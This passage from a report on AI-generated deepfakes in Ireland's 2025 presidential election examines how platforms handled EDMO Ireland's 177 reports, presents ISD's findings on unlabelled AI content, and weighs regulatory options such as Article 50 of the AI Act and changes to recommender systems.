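RTÉ found that some commenters under the video dismissed it as fake, while others apparently took it as real. The comments are a poor guide to how many people believed it, because most viewers never write one.

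The best available survey is the election study by the Electoral Commission (Coimisiún Toghcháin), which questioned the same 1,312 people three times. Its headline findings, in *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), do not cover who saw or believed the deepfake. The five most common reasons for not voting were being away, not knowing whom to vote for, being unable to decide, not being registered, and work. Believing that the election had been cancelled was not among them, but respondents chose their reasons from a list that may not have included it.

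The study's dates allow a better test. The second round of questions ran from 17 to 23 October, so some people may have answered before the video appeared and others in the two days after it. The Electoral Commission provides the raw data on request. If enough people answered on those last two days, a researcher could compare the two groups' voting intentions and then use the third round to check whether they had voted.

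## How did platforms treat other AI-generated election content, and what has changed since?

The Connolly video was far more convincing than most of the AI-generated content in the campaign. ISD describes one video in which Connolly and Heather Humphreys ride donkeys and a jockey in "spoil the vote" colours overtakes them. Others were nastier. In one TikTok clip, an AI-generated Connolly says she is a Freemason and loves money, the banks and Hamas.

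The fullest record of how platforms handled such material comes from EDMO Ireland, which reported 177 posts and accounts to them around the election and recorded the outcome of each. O'Brien and Culloty, who published the results in August 2026, found that platforms acted on 87 of the 177, including 13 of the 26 that involved AI.

### How the Rapid Response System works

EDMO Ireland sent its reports through the Rapid Response System. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation open this system for a few weeks around an election, with help from the European Commission. The system first ran for the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and then for elections in six countries, including France, Romania and Germany.

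For the Irish presidential election, it ran from late September to 4 November 2025 and covered Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn. X had left the code in 2023 and did not take part.

Meta and TikTok gave the researchers access to online reporting tools, while YouTube and LinkedIn told them which staff to contact. The companies agreed to review reports quickly and explain their decisions, but they did not have to remove anything. EDMO Ireland could report only content that seemed to break a platform's own rules. It also met company representatives online four times during the period.

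The platforms' rules on AI differ. YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic media. TikTok requires a label too, and bans AI-generated content that misleads people about matters of public importance. Meta says only that it "may" label content that carries a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on such matters. Most of these rules rely on uploaders to label their own content, and those who aim to deceive have no reason to do so.

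EDMO Ireland found posts by searching public content with software from NewsWhip, a social media tracking company, and by taking tips from fact-checkers and civil society groups. It compared each post with the platform's rules before reporting it. An analyst trained in digital forensics examined suspected AI content for signs such as unnatural movement and used two detection tools as a further check.

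### What happened to the 177 reports

In these results, "acted on" covers anything from adding a label to banning an account. The last column leaves out 49 images and videos of ballots that people posted on polling day.

| Platform | AI-generated items acted on | All items acted on | All items except ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8 of 9 | 14 of 29 (48%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| TikTok | 5 of 10 | 27 of 50 (54%) | 20 of 43 (47%) |
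| Instagram | 0 of 3 | 22 of 37 (59%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Facebook | 0 of 2 | 24 of 54 (44%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 2 | 0 of 7 (0%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Total | 13 of 26 (50%) | 87 of 177 (49%) | 38 of 128 (30%) |

The platforms removed or blocked all 49 pictures of ballots, which EDMO Ireland had reported as illegal because Irish law forbids people to share how they voted before the polls close. Without these pictures, the overall rate of action falls from 49 per cent (87 of 177 items) to 30 per cent (38 of 128). Instagram's rate falls from 59 per cent to 12, and Facebook's from 44 to 9. Instagram had the highest overall rate only because more than half of its reported items were pictures of ballots.

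Platforms acted on AI-generated content more often than on other election disinformation, probably because a moderator can tell that a video is artificial without deciding whether a political claim is true. They acted on 13 of 85 items of other disinformation. YouTube acted on none of the 13 disinformation items reported to it.

Even so, most of the AI-generated items stayed online. YouTube labelled seven videos and TikTok removed five. The other action was an account ban, apparently YouTube's termination of "RTE News AI". Meta told the researchers that it does not allow AI-generated impersonations. Four of the five AI-generated items on Facebook and Instagram showed real people, but Meta left all of them up without a label. It may have thought that such crude images would fool nobody, but if so, it did not explain this to EDMO Ireland.

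The figures also omit some of the most important reports. When researchers or fact-checkers found something particularly serious or urgent, they reported it to the platform themselves, through its ordinary channels or existing contacts. For example, Facebook's score excludes Meta's removal of the Connolly video.

These 177 items are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common AI-generated content was or what share of it platforms removed. Researchers could not see closed Facebook groups or private messages, and they could not count posts that platforms removed before anyone reported them. The AI figures are also so small that a single action by Instagram would have raised its rate from zero to a third.

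EDMO Ireland also decided for itself which posts broke the rules. The platforms often disagreed, and no independent body ruled on these disagreements. The platforms' view deserves some weight, because the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe upheld their decisions in more than 60% of the cases where it could review the content, according to ODIHR. However, those cases came from ordinary users, whereas EDMO Ireland's researchers had checked each post against the rules before reporting it.

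### Weak labels and inconsistent decisions

O'Brien and Culloty found no evidence that platforms scanned for AI-generated content and labelled it before anyone complained. Outsiders cannot rule out scanning, because they never see posts that a platform blocks at upload. But RTÉ reported that some of the videos on the fake RTÉ channel had been on YouTube for over a month, which suggests that any scanning missed them.

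YouTube's labels were weak even when the company applied them. They appear beside or over the video on YouTube's site but are not part of the file, so anyone who downloads the video and sends it to a WhatsApp group sends it without the label. One video showed realistic versions of the candidates and urged people to spoil their votes. YouTube put the label in the bottom left corner, where it was easy to miss.

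Decisions were also inconsistent. The same AI-generated content appeared on YouTube and TikTok on 7 October. After EDMO Ireland reported both copies, YouTube labelled its copy and TikTok took no action. TikTok removed several AI-generated videos from a single account but kept three others, including one showing an Irish politician in handcuffs. It also removed one of five posts claiming that the government had banned candidates from running, and could not explain to the researchers why it had kept the other four.

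The other companies' replies were no more informative. YouTube said none of the 13 disinformation posts broke its rules on election misinformation, although some claimed the vote was rigged. Nine of the posts came from accounts that earned money from their videos. Meta gave a similar answer about six posts with variants of a quotation falsely attributed to a High Court judge. It declined to act even though EDMO Ireland had sent it a fact-check by The Journal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland.

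In meetings, company representatives often seemed unfamiliar with the election. EDMO Ireland had warned the platforms before polling day that people would post pictures of their ballots, as voters had recently done in Moldova and Romania, but none had a policy ready. One company explained its position on the "spoil the vote" campaign five days after the election.

TikTok banned more accounts than the other platforms, but users could return almost immediately under a slightly different name. The company acknowledged that it needed to prevent this. Six months later, two of the people it had banned still appeared to be active on TikTok.

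Response times were less of a problem. TikTok took six hours on average to respond to a report, Meta eight and LinkedIn about 20, although many posts stayed up for days. Meta's quick replies were of limited use to the researchers because nearly all of them were refusals, except those about the ballot images.

### What ISD found without reporting posts

ISD and the Hope and Courage Collective, an Irish group that monitors hate and extremism, collected 172 examples of false or misleading political content from the six weeks before polling day. Of these, 85 were on X, 37 on Facebook, 36 on TikTok and 14 on YouTube. Platforms had added information, such as a fact-check or a link to official election advice, to only 4 per cent of the posts.

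They separately collected 43 election posts containing AI-generated media. Only 14 per cent, or about six posts, had a label saying so. The Freemason video had no label and was still online a week after the election, with over 4,500 views.

ISD's 14 per cent reflects whether posts had a label when researchers found them, while EDMO Ireland's 50 per cent reflects what platforms did after a complaint. Together they suggest that platforms label little AI-generated content until somebody reports it, although the projects looked at different sets of posts. The projects were not fully independent either, because the Hope and Courage Collective also passed posts to EDMO Ireland.

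ISD's count is most useful for its coverage of X, which accounted for almost half of the 172 posts. Researchers cannot report posts on X through the Rapid Response System, so if they find a deepfake there, they have to use X's ordinary reporting tools.

### The evaluation promised to the European Commission

A year after Jeremy Godfrey said Coimisiún na Meán would send the European Commission its evaluation of the election, there is no public version of it. Neither body appears to have announced any findings or penalties over the presidential election.

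Coimisiún na Meán may say more in its annual report for 2025, but that might not appear until early 2027, since its 2024 report is dated January 2026. On 23 April 2026, the Electoral Commission published a review of how the election ran, according to Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential election review makes recommendations for future elections* (2026).

There could be good reasons to keep the full evaluation private, since it may contain confidential company information or evidence that the European Commission wants to use in a case. But even a short summary would help candidates, who otherwise have no official account of which platforms failed to act on reports.

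ODIHR noted that Coimisiún na Meán had not reported any compliance notices or formal investigations in 2024 or during the 2025 campaign. On 2 December 2025, Coimisiún na Meán opened formal investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn under the DSA. The investigations concern Article 16, on how people report illegal content, and Article 25, which forbids designs that deceive or manipulate users.

These investigations resulted from the review of reporting tools that Coimisiún na Meán began in 2024. They could make it easier to report illegal deepfakes, but they will not determine whether TikTok was right to leave up half of the AI-generated posts that EDMO Ireland reported, because those reports concerned TikTok's own rules.

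### Would faster detection help?

The UK's election watchdog has planned a system to issue alerts about deepfakes within three hours, partly because of the Connolly video. How much such a system would have helped in Ireland depends on when the video went up, which is still disputed. If staff at Ireland's Electoral Commission saw it within minutes, as Art O'Leary said, a three-hour alert would have added nothing. But if it was online by 4pm, an alert by 7pm would have come more than three hours before they noticed it.

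Detection also helps only if the platform acts on it. EDMO Ireland found and reported 26 AI-generated items, and half stayed up unchanged. An early warning is probably most useful to the candidate and to broadcasters, who can tell voters that a video is fake without waiting for a platform to decide.

### Labelling duties under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties, so neither applied during the presidential election.

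The machine-readable mark looks more promising than the labels on YouTube. If it stays in the file when someone downloads a video, the next platform can detect the mark at upload and label the video without waiting for a complaint. But a forger can try to remove the mark or use a tool that never adds one. The duty to disclose a deepfake is even weaker against an anonymous prankster, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

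Godfrey told an Oireachtas committee that the AI Act does not constrain users of AI, according to RTÉ's *Media regulator suggests tougher laws for AI deepfakes*. He suggested changing the Act to ban companies from deploying systems that can produce intimate images of real people without their consent. That ban would not cover a fake news bulletin. A similar ban on tools that can imitate politicians would be much harder to defend, since it would also prevent satire.

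For now, the April 2026 edition of Coimisiún na Meán's candidate pack gives much the same advice on deepfakes as the 2024 pack did.

### Media literacy

In an opening statement to the Oireachtas committee on artificial intelligence in February 2026, EDMO Ireland (2026) called AI literacy essential but said it was mainly concerned about how major technology companies are using AI. Lessons in spotting fakes will become less useful as the fakes improve, so checking another source, as Barry Scannell did with the Connolly video, is a more durable habit.

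Platforms can help by pointing users to official information, but the evidence on whether they did so is mixed. ODIHR reports that Facebook and TikTok worked with the Electoral Commission to direct people who searched for election content to official sources. O'Brien and Culloty judged such efforts poor on every platform and noted that TikTok did not update its election fact-checking page during the campaign. Both accounts may be right, because a notice in the search results doesn't reach someone who comes across a fake in their feed.

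### Giving more weight to outside reports

Another option is to give civil society groups a stronger role in reporting content. When ODIHR published its assessment in July 2026, Coimisiún na Meán had still not given trusted flagger status to any civil society organisation. People who spoke to ODIHR's experts found the Rapid Response System useful for regular contact with platforms, but several doubted that reporting posts one at a time could hold the companies to account. The anti-racism network INAR had already urged other groups to withdraw from trusted flagger arrangements, arguing that they do nothing about the algorithms that spread abuse.

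Critics on the right say these groups have too much influence. Gript, a conservative Irish news site, covered a report by the judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives, which alleged that Coimisiún na Meán had worked with the EU and "biased fact-checkers" before the 2024 and 2025 elections to disadvantage conservative and populist parties. Platforms turned down 70 per cent of EDMO Ireland's reports outside the ballot images, which does not suggest that fact-checkers control what platforms remove. The results do not show whether EDMO Ireland chose posts fairly. O'Brien and Culloty published totals and examples, but a full list of the reported posts would let critics check this.

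### Changing what platforms recommend

ISD wants regulators to concentrate on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. It argues that most of the harmful stories it found spread widely because these systems favour posts that provoke outrage. This is plausible, but ISD's published figures don't show whether it is true, because they include 5.6 million views on X, TikTok and YouTube without separating views that came from recommendations from those that came through followers or shared links.

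Coimisiún na Meán once proposed a rule of this kind for its Online Safety Code, which covers video-sharing platforms based in Ireland. Platforms would have had to turn off recommendations based on profiling by default. According to ODIHR, the regulator later dropped the idea, saying that the DSA was a better way to address the issue. People who spoke to ODIHR's experts regretted that the government's disinformation strategy of April 2025 contained no measures on recommender algorithms. Turning off profiling-based recommendations by default could slow the spread of a deepfake that nobody has yet noticed, which no reporting system can do. It would also change how people find all other content, so platforms would probably resist it.

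The Law Society of Ireland's *Election integrity report* followed in October 2026 and drew on EDMO Ireland's research. EDMO Ireland announced it under a headline that began "Regulation isn't enough". That may be true, but the DSA's election duties have not yet been properly tested in Ireland, because no platform has faced a penalty over an Irish election.
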